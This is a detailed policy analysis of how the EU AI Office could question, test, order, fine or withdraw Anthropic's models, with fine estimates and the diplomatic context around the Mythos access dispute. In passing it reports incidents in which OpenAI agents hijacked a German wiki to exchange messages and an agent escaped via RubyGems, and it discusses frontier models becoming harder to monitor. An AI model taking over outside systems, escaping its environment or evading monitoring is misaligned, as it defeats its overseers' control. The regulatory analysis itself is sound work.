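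#### What a "simple request" requires

Accounts differ on whether the companies had to answer. Euractiv reported that the law obliges them to, but that the Commission would send a second request before it could fine a company for not answering. Hardwareluxx noted in October that the Commission distinguishes between a simple request and one made by formal decision, and that the form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was not public. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, has since reported in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the August letters were titled "Simple request for information".

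Article 91 of the AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the provider to supply the information requested. Article 101 allows fines both for failing to comply and for giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers, whether deliberately or through negligence. The word "request" in Article 91's title probably causes confusion because EU competition law lets a company decline a simple request, although it risks a fine if it gives a misleading answer, and only a formal decision compels it to reply. The AI Act does not make this distinction.

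On the best reading, a simple request creates a legal duty to answer, but the Commission would normally repeat the demand before punishing silence. A false or incomplete answer is riskier than silence, because the company would commit an offence as soon as it gave one.

Under the Code's Transparency chapter, which Zacherl reproduces, signatories also promise to answer Article 91 requests within the period each request sets. If Anthropic ignored a request, it would break that promise as well as violate the Act.

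The AI Office can also request records that the Code does not require companies to send unprompted. Commitment 10 requires signatories to keep track of their key decisions on systemic risk, keep detailed descriptions of their tests and safeguards, and provide these records when the Office asks. Anthropic would have to produce its record of a failed safeguard test if a request covered it, but the Office may not know to ask for it.

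### Two OpenAI cases in September

In early September, OpenAI confirmed that its agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki for two months and used it to exchange messages. Outside researchers, not OpenAI or the AI Office, found the activity, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. OpenAI filed an incident report, but Regnier would not say when, so the public cannot tell whether it met the deadline. He said such reports are "not just a tick-box" and must be precise about the planned remedies.

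The wiki case is also hard to fit into the Code's deadlines because nobody has shown measurable harm. The Next Web points out that unintended behaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline. The same could be true of a safeguard that failed without anyone exploiting it.

Later that month, a Commission spokesperson said the Office knew of the RubyGems escape and was in contact with OpenAI, although the company had filed no formal report, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. Informal contact had thus given the Office some knowledge of the escape, but not the precise account of causes and remedies that a formal report requires.

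### The November questions

On Friday 6 November, the Office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. Virkkunen announced this a few days later in Lisbon, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. She said that companies had answered the August requests and that the Office was still analysing their replies.

The new questions were more specific. According to a Rapporteur article summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents had happened, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had since changed their risk assessment, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming technically harder to monitor.

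The question about monitoring comes closest to covering an unmet safeguard. If Anthropic's case for a model depends on monitoring the model's behavior, and its staff can no longer do that reliably, an accurate answer would reveal the weakness even without an incident.

Virkkunen said that the companies had filed incident reports as the Act requires, but that Brussels had learned of some cases from the press. Both statements can be true if the companies did not report some incidents or reported them late. She said the Office had seen individual reports but lacked an overall view, partly because companies do not always know what their agents are doing.

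That explanation fits Anthropic's review of old test runs better than OpenAI's wiki case. The Next Web, citing Reuters, reports that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company spoke publicly. Virkkunen did not say which companies' incidents she had read about in the press. Officials' account of July suggests that Anthropic's first three incidents were not among them, but too little is public to conclude that Anthropic has reported everything.

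The press would also be a poor source on unmet safeguards. An escaped agent leaves traces on other people's systems, where outsiders can find them, but evidence of a failed safeguard test may exist only inside the company. The company would know about the problem from the start, so the Office would depend much more on the company's willingness to disclose it.

In November, a group of civil society organisations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers raised a similar concern, writing to EU leaders that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves. According to Uuk, they want the EU to be able to verify claims about matters such as computing power and test results. Verification would help the Office catch an inaccurate Model Report, but the Office would not receive the report any sooner.

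In October, Constantin relayed a Euronews report that the Office was "investigating" both companies. Virkkunen's remarks in Lisbon suggest a more limited inquiry, because she described requests for information as the usual first step, which investigations could follow. As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published the companies' answers or announced a formal investigation of Anthropic.

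## What could the Commission order or fine, and what would it cost Anthropic?

The Commission could order Anthropic to restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU, and could fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a decision in 2026, that ceiling is only about $138 million, because it is based on Anthropic's revenue in 2025, which was much smaller. For a decision in 2027, it will probably be $1.5 billion or more. A long absence from the European market would probably cost more than a fine in either year. None of these powers expressly lets the Commission stop a company from training a model.

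### Asking questions and testing the model

The Commission can demand information (Article 91), test a model (Article 92), order measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the first three powers as designed to escalate in sequence. So far the Commission appears to have used only Article 91, for the requests it sent in August and November.

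The sequence of testing, orders and fines is mostly a matter of practice rather than a legal requirement. The Commission can fine a provider without first ordering it to do anything, and can order some measures without first testing the model.

According to Christoph, the AI Office can evaluate a model when the information it has gathered is insufficient, or when the Scientific Panel alerts it to a systemic risk. It can request access through an API (the interface other software uses to reach a model) or by other technical means, including source code. It can appoint experts from the panel to do the testing. Before requesting access, it may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider about its internal tests and safeguards.

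An evaluation lets the Office test for itself whether a provider's safeguards work as claimed. If Anthropic reported that account monitoring made up for a weak cyber filter, the Office's testers could attempt the attacks that the filter should have blocked and see whether the monitoring caught them. If Anthropic refused access, the Commission could fine it for the refusal alone.

Unless Anthropic gave the Office access before release, such a test would be unlikely to finish until customers had been using the model for some weeks. The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most of a provider's own tests, and the Office would also have to find testers and agree on access.

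### What the Commission can order

Article 93(1), which the European Commission's *Article 93* page reproduces as it stood in July 2026, lets the Commission "request" three kinds of measure where "necessary and appropriate". A provider that does not comply risks a fine, so these requests are orders in practice:

- **Compliance with Articles 53 and 54.** These articles contain the duties on documentation and copyright, and the duty of providers outside the EU to appoint a representative there.
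- **Mitigation measures.** The Commission can order these only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern of a systemic risk at Union level".
- **Restriction, withdrawal or recall.** The Commission can have the provider limit the model's availability on the market or take it off the market.

The Commission's power to order compliance does not cover Article 55, which contains the duties on systemic risk. Christoph's summary of it as a power to make providers "comply with [their] obligations" is therefore too broad. The Commission could order Anthropic to publish a missing summary of its training data, but it would have to use one of its other two powers if Anthropic released a model without a safeguard that Anthropic's own framework required.

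The Commission can order Anthropic to add the safeguard only after an Article 92 evaluation. Read literally, the rule applies even if Anthropic admitted in its Model Report that the filter had failed, because a provider's own report is not an Article 92 evaluation. The Office could use Anthropic's results to decide what to test, which would shorten the work. It would still have to show a serious concern, supported by evidence, about a risk large enough to matter at EU level.

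The power to restrict or withdraw a model has no such condition. On the wording alone, if the Commission had not tested a model, it could have the model withdrawn but could not order the provider to repair a filter. This is odd because withdrawal is the harsher measure. But EU law requires authorities to act proportionately, which means not using a severe measure where a milder one would work. Anthropic would have a strong argument against a withdrawal order if the Commission had neither tested the model nor asked for a repair. The argument would be weaker in an emergency, for example if criminals were already using the model to attack hospitals.

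The Commission can also fine a provider for breaching Article 55 itself. Article 101 allows fines for any infringement of "the relevant provisions of this Regulation", without requiring an evaluation or an earlier order. In some cases, the Commission could therefore fine Anthropic for a missing safeguard before it had the power to order the company to install one. The threat of a fine may often be enough to get the safeguard installed, but that threat depends on the Commission being able to prove a breach of the vague duty to "assess and mitigate".

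#### Could it halt training?

Article 93 does not mention training. Restriction, withdrawal and recall limit a model's availability on the market, so they do not stop a company from training a model on its own computers.

The Commission could argue that "mitigation measures", a broader term, includes stopping further training of a model already on sale in the EU, or no longer using that model to build its successor. It would first need an evaluation showing a serious EU-level risk, and then a reason why restricting sales was not enough. For a new model that Anthropic had not released, it would also have to show that the order was allowed despite the Act's exclusion of development work before release.

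A court might accept such an order for a released model that had already caused serious harm, but it would be much less likely to accept one that stopped Anthropic from starting its next large training run. The Commission's influence over whether Anthropic starts that run is therefore mostly commercial. A model that Anthropic cannot sell in Europe will earn back less of its training cost.

### Commitments that become binding

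Before requesting a measure, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the provider. If the provider of a model with systemic risk offers during this dialogue to implement mitigation measures, the Commission can make that offer binding by decision and declare that there are "no further grounds for action". Christoph compares this to EU competition law, under which a company can settle a case by promising to change its conduct, without a formal finding that it broke the law.

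This procedure offers the clearest way to an enforceable pause. Anthropic can probably end the pause it announced on 30 November whenever it likes. But if it offered a similar pause during a structured dialogue, to reduce a systemic risk in the EU, the Commission could make the offer legally binding. Anthropic would have to agree, and it would probably do so only if it expected something worse otherwise.

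Such a settlement would spare the Commission from having to prove a breach and Anthropic from a public finding against it. Christoph warns that vague, non-binding promises would show companies that the Office was reluctant to confront them. A useful commitment would name the safeguard, a test it must pass and what Anthropic may do with the model in the meantime.

The Act is less clear about what would happen if Anthropic broke a binding commitment. Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with a measure "requested under Article 93", but providers offer commitments themselves. The Commission would probably treat the failure as a breach of the Act or go back to ordering measures. Anthropic could argue that neither route fits the wording, so the Commission would be wise to set out the consequences in the decision that makes the commitment binding.

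### The right to be heard and to go to court

Article 101 (reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 101* page) requires the Commission to send a provider its preliminary findings and give it a chance to respond before fining it. The Commission must also adopt detailed procedural rules for these cases by implementing act. Article 94 applies the procedural rights in the EU's general rules on product surveillance to orders under Article 93. These rights normally give a company at least ten working days to respond, except in urgent cases.

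The Court of Justice has "unlimited jurisdiction" over fines. It can cancel or reduce a fine but also increase it, so an appeal carries some risk. For orders to withdraw a model, the Court conducts its ordinary review of whether the Commission acted lawfully.

Appealing a fine or an order does not automatically suspend it. In competition cases, companies can usually provide a bank guarantee instead of paying a fine while they appeal. No similar arrangement covers lost sales. If the Commission ordered a Claude model off the EU market, Anthropic would have to stop selling it there during the case unless it persuaded the court to suspend the order. Anthropic might already have replaced the model by the time it won.

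### How large a fine could be

The Commission can fine a provider only if it acted intentionally or negligently, and the maximum is 3% of worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11* interprets turnover as that of the whole corporate group. The Commission sets the amount according to the nature, gravity and duration of the breach, and must take account of any commitments under Article 93(3) or the Code.

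Article 101 sets the same ceiling for a breach of Article 55, a misleading answer to a request for information, a refusal to give access to a model and a failure to carry out an ordered measure. Christoph gives a lower ceiling of 1% or €7.5 million for the information and access failures, but that figure comes from Article 99(5), which covers misleading information given to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems, as the table in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* shows. The Act's highest ceiling, 7% or €35 million, is for banned AI practices and would not apply to an unmet safeguard.

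Anthropic's turnover was $4.59 billion in 2025 and $33.24 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to figures from its share prospectus reported in Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months*. US rules require audited annual accounts in a prospectus, but the 2026 figures are interim. Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* gives revenue of $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third, which leaves about $4.7 billion for the first. Anthropic thus earned more in the first three months of 2026 than in all of 2025, which shows how quickly the previous year's turnover becomes out of date.

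The table shows the resulting ceilings, assuming that the "preceding" year is the one before the Commission's decision, as in EU competition law. Only the first row uses a completed year.

| Year of decision | Turnover used | Amount | 3% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2026** | Actual revenue in 2025 | $4.59 billion | $138 million |
| **2027** | 2026, if fourth-quarter revenue equals the third quarter's | $50.2 billion | $1.51 billion |
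| **2027** | 2026, if revenue grows 47% again in the fourth quarter | $58.1 billion | $1.74 billion |
| **2028** | 2027, if revenue stays at the third-quarter 2026 rate all year | $67.8 billion | $2.04 billion |

The fine for the same conduct could therefore be about eleven times as large if the Commission decided in January 2027 rather than a few weeks earlier. Even if the Commission had been ready to decide a case in 2026, it would have had little reason to hurry.

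Anthropic could easily pay any of these amounts. Its revenue was about $184 million a day in the third quarter, so the 2026 ceiling equals roughly 18 hours of revenue and the lower estimate for 2027 about eight days. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments on 30 September, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). A fine of $1.5 billion would take a little over 1% of that, not counting the money from November's share sale.

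A $1.5 billion fine would exceed Anthropic's operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter, and the company made an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its reported losses would not lower the maximum fine, which depends on turnover. Most of the $104 billion net loss for the first nine months came from accounting charges on convertible notes.

Article 101 requires fines to be "effective, proportionate and dissuasive", but the ceiling may make a dissuasive fine impossible for a company growing this fast. If releasing a model three months early were worth several billion dollars, a company that cared only about money could release it, pay the maximum fine and still profit. The Commission might be able to add a second fine if the company then ignored an order to restrict the model, since Article 101 lists that failure separately. But the article sets no daily penalty for continuing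 to ignore the order. It mentions a "periodic penalty payment" when describing how to set the amount, but doesn't expressly empower the Commission to impose one.

### What losing European sales would cost

Anthropic's sales in the EU are not public. The United States accounted for nearly two-thirds of revenue in 2025, according to Reuters' *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026). That leaves roughly $1.6 billion for all other countries combined.

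In November 2025, Anthropic called Europe, the Middle East and Africa its fastest-growing region. CNA's *AI startup Anthropic expands in Europe with offices in Paris, Munich* reports that the company said its run-rate revenue there had grown more than nine times in a year. A run rate projects recent sales over a full year, so it is not revenue already earned. The region also includes countries outside the EU, such as the United Kingdom and Switzerland. Tech.eu's *Anthropic to open offices in Paris and Munich* (2025) notes that Anthropic gave no specific revenue figures. It names L'Oréal, BMW, SAP, Lovable and N26 among the European companies that work with Claude.

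A year without EU sales would cost Anthropic more than a $1.5 billion fine, the lower estimate of the 2027 ceiling, if the EU provides more than 2.2% of its revenue. This assumes annual revenue of about $68 billion, based on the pace of the third quarter. The EU figure is not available, but the share is very likely higher than 2.2%, given how many large European companies use Claude.

If the EU accounted for 10% of Anthropic's revenue, a figure chosen only for illustration, Anthropic would earn about $130 million a week there. One week off the EU market would cost it nearly as much in revenue as the largest fine possible in 2026, and twelve weeks would cost more than a $1.5 billion fine.

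These sums are for the loss of all European sales, but the Commission would probably act against only one model. Customers could move to an older Claude model still on sale, and Anthropic would then keep part of the revenue, depending on what competitors offered. A company that chose Claude for coding might stay if the older model were nearly as good, but leave if a rival's newest model were clearly better.

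Losing European sales would reduce Anthropic's revenue without saving it much money. The company has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. It would owe most of this whether or not Europeans used Claude. But it could use the idle computers for customers elsewhere or for research. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, expects Anthropic to need even more computing power than it has reserved. If he is right, the company could recover some of the loss by selling the capacity in other markets.

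The effect on future growth may be more serious. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who pay by usage, so it would fall as soon as they stopped using the model. Financial Express reports "net revenue retention" of about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. If a European bank switched to a competitor during a withdrawal, Anthropic would lose the future growth in that bank's spending. The bank might also be slow to return, having learned that a regulator could interrupt the service.

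Anthropic made 47% of its 2025 sales through Amazon and Google, which sell Claude to their own cloud customers. A withdrawal from the EU would have to cover those channels, so it would affect both companies too. They are also large investors in Anthropic and major suppliers of its computing power, so they would have a reason to want the dispute settled and some means of pressing for a settlement.

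### The risks in the prospectus

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October 2026 and listed its shares on 19 November. It warned investors that dangerous abilities might emerge only after release, leading to "the need to withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*). Article 93 allows the Commission to demand much the same steps, although the warning concerns the models' behaviour rather than any particular law.

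Anthropic also warned that its position on AI safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action", according to *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026). Companies list almost every conceivable risk in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so neither passage shows that Anthropic expects the Commission to act against it.

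The prospectus also describes a past withdrawal of two models. In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce imposed worldwide export restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled them for all customers to make sure it complied. The Department later lifted the restrictions and Anthropic restored the models, according to Mint's *Anthropic warns government views of its AI could affect business*. Anthropic told investors that similar measures could happen again and could harm its reputation whatever the outcome.

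That episode was wider than anything the Commission could order, because it affected customers everywhere. Anthropic's revenue still rose by 47% in the following quarter. This suggests that the company can survive a short interruption, but it is weak evidence about how the company would fare in a year-long withdrawal from one region, during which European customers could buy from its competitors.

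Anthropic is now a listed company, so it also has to consider its share price. At the offer price of $83, its outstanding shares were worth about $1.1 trillion, so a 1% fall would cost shareholders about $11 billion, several times the highest fine in the table. Share prices can move by more than that for many reasons. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on the first day of trading and closed at $97.17, a fall of about 13%.

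A lower share price would make it more expensive for Anthropic to raise money or pay staff in shares, though it would not take cash from the company directly. Public shareholders could not force the company to change course, because the seven founders hold 50.1% of the ordinary vote and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) also describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Its directors would therefore have a good legal answer to investors who complained that a safety delay had cost them money.

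### How likely is the Commission to use these powers?

The AI Office prefers to start with technical compliance dialogues. The European Commission says the Office may use its formal powers where these "are not sufficient", and that it has built the structures and skills to do so.

Christoph was more doubtful in May 2026. He said the unit that supervises models with systemic risk was small, and that even fewer independent people were able to evaluate those models. He cited a report by Pour Demain, a policy organisation, which found the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Pour Demain campaigns for stronger enforcement, so its estimate may be too high, but the Code's drafters also wanted many more staff.

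The 2026 amendments have since given the Office more work. It now also supervises AI systems whose provider also built the underlying model, which would include Anthropic's own Claude products, and systems built into very large online platforms. But the European Commission has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, to advise the Office on testing and evaluation. In November, according to Uuk, the Office presented an overview of new capabilities, incidents and the automation of AI research to the Act's Advisory Forum. This is some progress on a gap the drafters had pointed out.

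A shortage of staff limits some of the Commission's powers more than others. A few officials can send questions to 30 companies, but evaluating a frontier model takes specialists, computing power and weeks of work. The Commission cannot order mitigation measures without an evaluation, so the shortage also limits its power to order them, which is the power best suited to cases where a company has not met a safeguard.

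The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, is the closest precedent. Its duties for the largest platforms began in August 2023, and Christoph notes that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months, followed by cases against TikTok, AliExpress and Meta. The Commission issued its first fine under the Act, €120 million against X, in December 2025, two years after opening that case.

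If an AI Act case opened in early 2027 took as long, a fine would come in early 2029. The delay would probably raise the maximum fine, because Anthropic's turnover is growing, but the model concerned would be long out of date. Christoph argues that the early platform cases still had an effect, because companies took the law more seriously once the Commission asked questions and published preliminary findings. He adds that the platform team had more staff and experience from competition cases.

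The AI Office has moved at a similar speed so far. Christoph had asked whether it would question companies routinely or wait for something to go wrong, and the August requests suggest it will question them routinely. November's open letter to EU leaders, which Pour Demain also signed, called for all the steps that could follow those requests, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market. The letter adds political pressure but doesn't oblige the Commission to act. The Commission must also consider how the US government would respond to an order against an American company.

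If Anthropic admits that a safeguard is late and is working to finish it, the Commission will most likely ask more questions and negotiate a commitment. A fine is more plausible if the company misleads the AI Office, because the Commission could prove from documents that an answer was false, without showing how much risk is too much. The Commission would probably order the withdrawal of a major Claude model only after a serious incident in Europe, or if Anthropic refused to fix a danger that the Office's own tests had confirmed.

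## What would a dispute with Brussels cost Anthropic diplomatically?

In a dispute, Anthropic would probably lose goodwill and some influence over European AI policy, but little more unless the Commission used its legal powers. In 2026, EU bodies spent five months trying to get access to Anthropic's most powerful cybersecurity model. The visible consequences for the company were complaints, a warning and an opportunity for OpenAI. The US government, not Brussels, interrupted Anthropic's business in Europe that summer.

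### The dispute over Claude Mythos

In early April 2026, Anthropic presented Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to vetted organisations. Under Project Glasswing, these organisations could use it to repair weaknesses before attackers found them. Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026) reports about 40 partners, including Amazon, Apple and Google. The only one outside the United States was the UK's AI Security Institute.

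On 17 April, the Commission confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic about its models, including those not yet available in the EU, RTÉ reported. By early May, Commission officials had met the company and were studying what Mythos meant for EU policy, according to Singh's *European Commission in talks with Anthropic on Mythos* (2026).

The talks then became more strained. Anthropic declined to meet members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came "at short notice" (LaCasse, *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*). The following week, OpenAI offered the Commission access to its new cyber model. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said the Commission had held "four or five meetings" with Anthropic but that its talks with the two companies were "at different stages" (The Parliament Magazine, *Anthropic shuts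 the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*).

Regnier also warned that once the AI Office's enforcement powers began in August, the Commission would "ensure to receive, if needed" access to Mythos. Lucilla Sioli, the director of the AI Office, was milder, telling members of the Parliament that Anthropic would come under her office's jurisdiction and that she hoped it would honour the Code if it released Mythos to the public.

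In late May, Commission officials planned a visit to San Francisco to ask for information and access, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). That weekend, Anthropic told the Commission that ENISA could join Project Glasswing, as Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported on 1 June.

The two sides still had to agree on the terms of the offer, including, according to Info.sk, what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return. American export restrictions then complicated the talks. On 1 July, the Commission said the offer had "not yet concretely materialized in effective access", according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026).

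ENISA got access to Mythos 5 only in September. Regnier confirmed on September 10 that the agency was testing the model, but a Commission spokesperson said ENISA would not receive the newest version, Mythos 5.1, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then ENISA was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

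### What moved Anthropic?

The offer came within days of the planned San Francisco visit, which supports the Commission's explanation that its intensive talks with the company had worked. Competition may also have helped. OpenAI had by then been working with the EU on cyber defence for about a month, according to HWSW's *Az EU is hozzáférhet az Anthropic Mythoshoz*. Analysts thought this early cooperation could give OpenAI a lasting advantage, though greater openness also makes technical secrets harder to protect.

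The August warning was probably weaker than it sounded. Anthropic could probably have resisted a compulsory test as long as it kept Mythos off the EU market. Anthropic also gave ENISA access through its own voluntary programme, whereas the AI Office carries out evaluations under the Act. The warning would have mattered more if Anthropic hoped to sell Mythos in Europe later, because it would then have had to deal with the Office anyway.

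Anthropic may not have been free to share the model abroad. HWSW reports that the company needed special permission from the US government, which generally opposed such sharing. Some of Anthropic's apparent reluctance may therefore have been due to the government's opposition. That would not explain why Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament, since it could have discussed the risks without handing over the model.

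Anthropic's decision not to give ENISA Mythos 5.1 is better evidence of how much Brussels could demand, because the Commission had its enforcement powers by then. The UK's institute did not get the model either, according to Business Standard's source, so Anthropic was apparently not singling out the EU. Regnier still praised the company's "constructive engagement". Anthropic could hold back its latest model and remain on good terms with the Commission, at least in public.

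### Did the Commission want safety or access?

The Commission wanted both but asked for access. In April, Regnier cited the duty to assess and mitigate risks. In June, he said that access would help clarify the risks and that other powerful models were coming. Sioli had similarly warned the Parliament in May that models like Mythos would strain Europe's "capacity to defend".

These statements concern Europe's defences more than Anthropic's safeguards. With Mythos, ENISA could look for flaws in European software, as Amazon and Apple had been able to do in their own since April. The Commission did not publicly ask Anthropic to delay the model or strengthen its protections.

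Restricting Mythos was a safeguard. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* describes the limited release as an example of the staged access that the Code suggests. The Commission was therefore asking Anthropic to loosen the kind of restriction that the Code recommends. The request was reasonable because a public cybersecurity agency is an obvious candidate for vetted access. EU sources also told Il Sole 24 Ore (*EU sources*) that their priority was a framework for secure access.

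The Mythos dispute is therefore evidence that even a cautious release can cause diplomatic trouble if it gives American companies something that European authorities lack. It is weak evidence of how Brussels would treat a company that released a model too early.

The diplomatic trouble might have been worse if Mythos had caused a serious attack in Europe. But by 1 June, Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026) described early fears about the model as apparently "overstated". Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, had already told the Parliament that frontier AI was "not security's doomsday", although he expected a few painful years.

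### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June, less than two weeks after the Commission announced Anthropic's offer, the US government cited national security and ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to its most advanced models. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to DW. Anthropic responded by switching off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all users.

Two weeks later, the US government let more than 100 American companies and institutions use Mythos 5 again, according to *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model* (Fatimah, 2026). The government lifted the export controls on both models at the end of June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. Foreign institutions' access to Mythos remained uncertain, Business Standard reports.

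The Commission had replied on 14 June. According to Insider.gr, Regnier agreed that the new models raised serious cybersecurity concerns but said emergency measures should not discriminate against partners and allies. He called the order another example of why Europe must strengthen its technological sovereignty, meaning its ability to rely on its own technology.

Regnier aimed this complaint at Washington, but it may still hurt Anthropic. A European government that was considering Claude for its public services had just seen the US government force the company to switch off its best models. In November, European Council president António Costa invited EU leaders to a meeting on AI, and the main theme of his invitation was how to depend less on American and Chinese technology, according to the Armenian news site mitk.am (2026).

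Becoming independent would be slow and expensive for Europe. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen put the investment needed at €500 billion or more, according to Report.az's *Costa* (2026). All American AI companies would lose business if Europe succeeded, and Anthropic can do little about US export policy. But its own dispute with Brussels would give European governments one more reason to prefer a local supplier.

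### Would Washington protect Anthropic?

On 23 July, the Commission fined Google €890 million for breaching the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on dominant online platforms. The next day, President Donald Trump threatened a "substantial" tariff and an investigation under Section 301 of the US Trade Act, which allows tariffs in response to discriminatory foreign practices (The Straits Times, *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*).

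Mason reports in *Trump threatens fresh EU tariffs after $1 billion Google antitrust fine* that a new investigation would take months, though Trump could revive a dormant one into European taxes on digital services. Mason adds that Trump has carried out some of his tariff threats and retreated from others. Both sides also had a 2025 deal to protect, which capped American tariffs on most EU goods at 15%.

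#### The case that Washington would shield the company

The largest possible AI Act fine on Anthropic in 2027 would probably exceed the fine on Google, so it could provoke a similar reaction. Tariffs would hurt European carmakers and other exporters that have nothing to do with AI, and their governments might press the Commission to settle even if Anthropic didn't ask for help.

At a G20 innovation summit around the start of September, the US government urged other countries to avoid Europe's approach to AI regulation, according to Axios' *EU tech chief* (2026). Andrew Puzder, the US ambassador to the EU, said in September that Washington would not let others regulate American companies so heavily that the US could no longer stay ahead of China (caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE pledează pentru adoptarea unor norme globale privind inteligența artificială*).

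So far this protection has been only partly effective. Trump said he had "consistently warned" the EU about its treatment of American companies, and the Commission fined Google anyway. A week after the tariff threat, it announced 38 more staff for the AI Office, according to Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2*. It then questioned AI companies, including Anthropic.

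American pressure seems more likely to affect the harsher measures. Civil society groups worried about this before August, when they urged the Commission to use its new powers "with confidence and resolve". Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of those groups, said the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years" (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Four months later, the Commission had apparently gone no further than asking questions. Fear of tariffs could explain that, but so could the normal pace of a new regulator.

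#### The case that Anthropic would be exposed on both sides

Anthropic is not an obvious favourite of the Trump administration. The Parliament Magazine describes a major clash between the two over military uses of AI, and the June order followed. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, continues to warn about AI safety, and Trump has dismissed such warnings as a "hoax". Trump could still defend the company simply because it is American.

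The subject of the dispute would matter too. The US government could easily denounce a European fine for missing documents. Objecting would be more awkward if the Commission restricted a Claude model because of its hacking abilities, since the US government did much the same in June.

Anthropic could also face conflicting orders. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* argues that American AI companies now answer to two governments that want to review models before release, each with its own thresholds and timetable. If the AI Office demanded to test a model that Washington had barred from export, Anthropic would have to break the American order or refuse the European one.

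ENISA's long wait for Mythos was a mild version of this problem. In a sharper dispute, the Commission would probably hesitate to punish Anthropic for obeying its own government. But if the Commission could not check the model's risks, it could still restrict sales in Europe, and Anthropic would lose the income from those sales even though it had not chosen the conflict.

American backing is therefore more likely to protect Anthropic from a large fine or a withdrawal order than from questions, public criticism or a loss of trust. Anthropic would also look insincere if it asked Trump to threaten tariffs over a regulator's decision, because the company publicly supports AI regulation.

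### The push for a global agreement

In late September, Commission vice-president Henna Virkkunen said American opposition would not stop the EU from seeking international rules on AI safety, according to mitk.am. Finland and Norway had proposed an international safety body, and the EU had just backed the proposal, which 20 other countries had signed. German digital minister Karsten Wildberger wanted a body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, caleaeuropeana.ro reported.

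Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the US midterm elections on 3 November. According to a Financial Times report that Uuk summarises, the EU then renewed its push for a deal because it believed that a weakened Trump and voters' anger at technology companies would make one more likely. Von der Leyen saw an opening to discuss global AI governance with Congress but expected it to take time. Virkkunen was pursuing the issue through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations.

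The midterms probably changed less than Brussels hoped. *How the Midterms Could Deflate the AI Bubble* (Bertoldi and Buti, 2026) points out that Democrats lack the 60 Senate votes normally needed to pass an AI law. Trump has also threatened a veto, which only two-thirds majorities in both chambers could override. He would still negotiate any international agreement, so Congress could press him but could not make a deal with Brussels itself.

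EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin on 13 November and agreed to return to it in February 2027. Before the meeting, Finland and Estonia called for EU-level measures to deal with serious AI incidents and an independent European capacity to evaluate the most advanced models, according to caleaeuropeana.ro's *UE are nevoie de un plan de intervenție în cazul incidentelor grave*.

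#### Hungary's proposal

Hungary's plan would affect Anthropic's scaling most directly. In an informal paper in October, Hungary proposed a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts who could take part in a model's development and testing. They could assess the risks and, if necessary, slow or stop development, according to 444's *Tanács Zoltán* (2026). Hungary also called for security-cleared evaluators and a network of national contact points for when a company loses control of a model.

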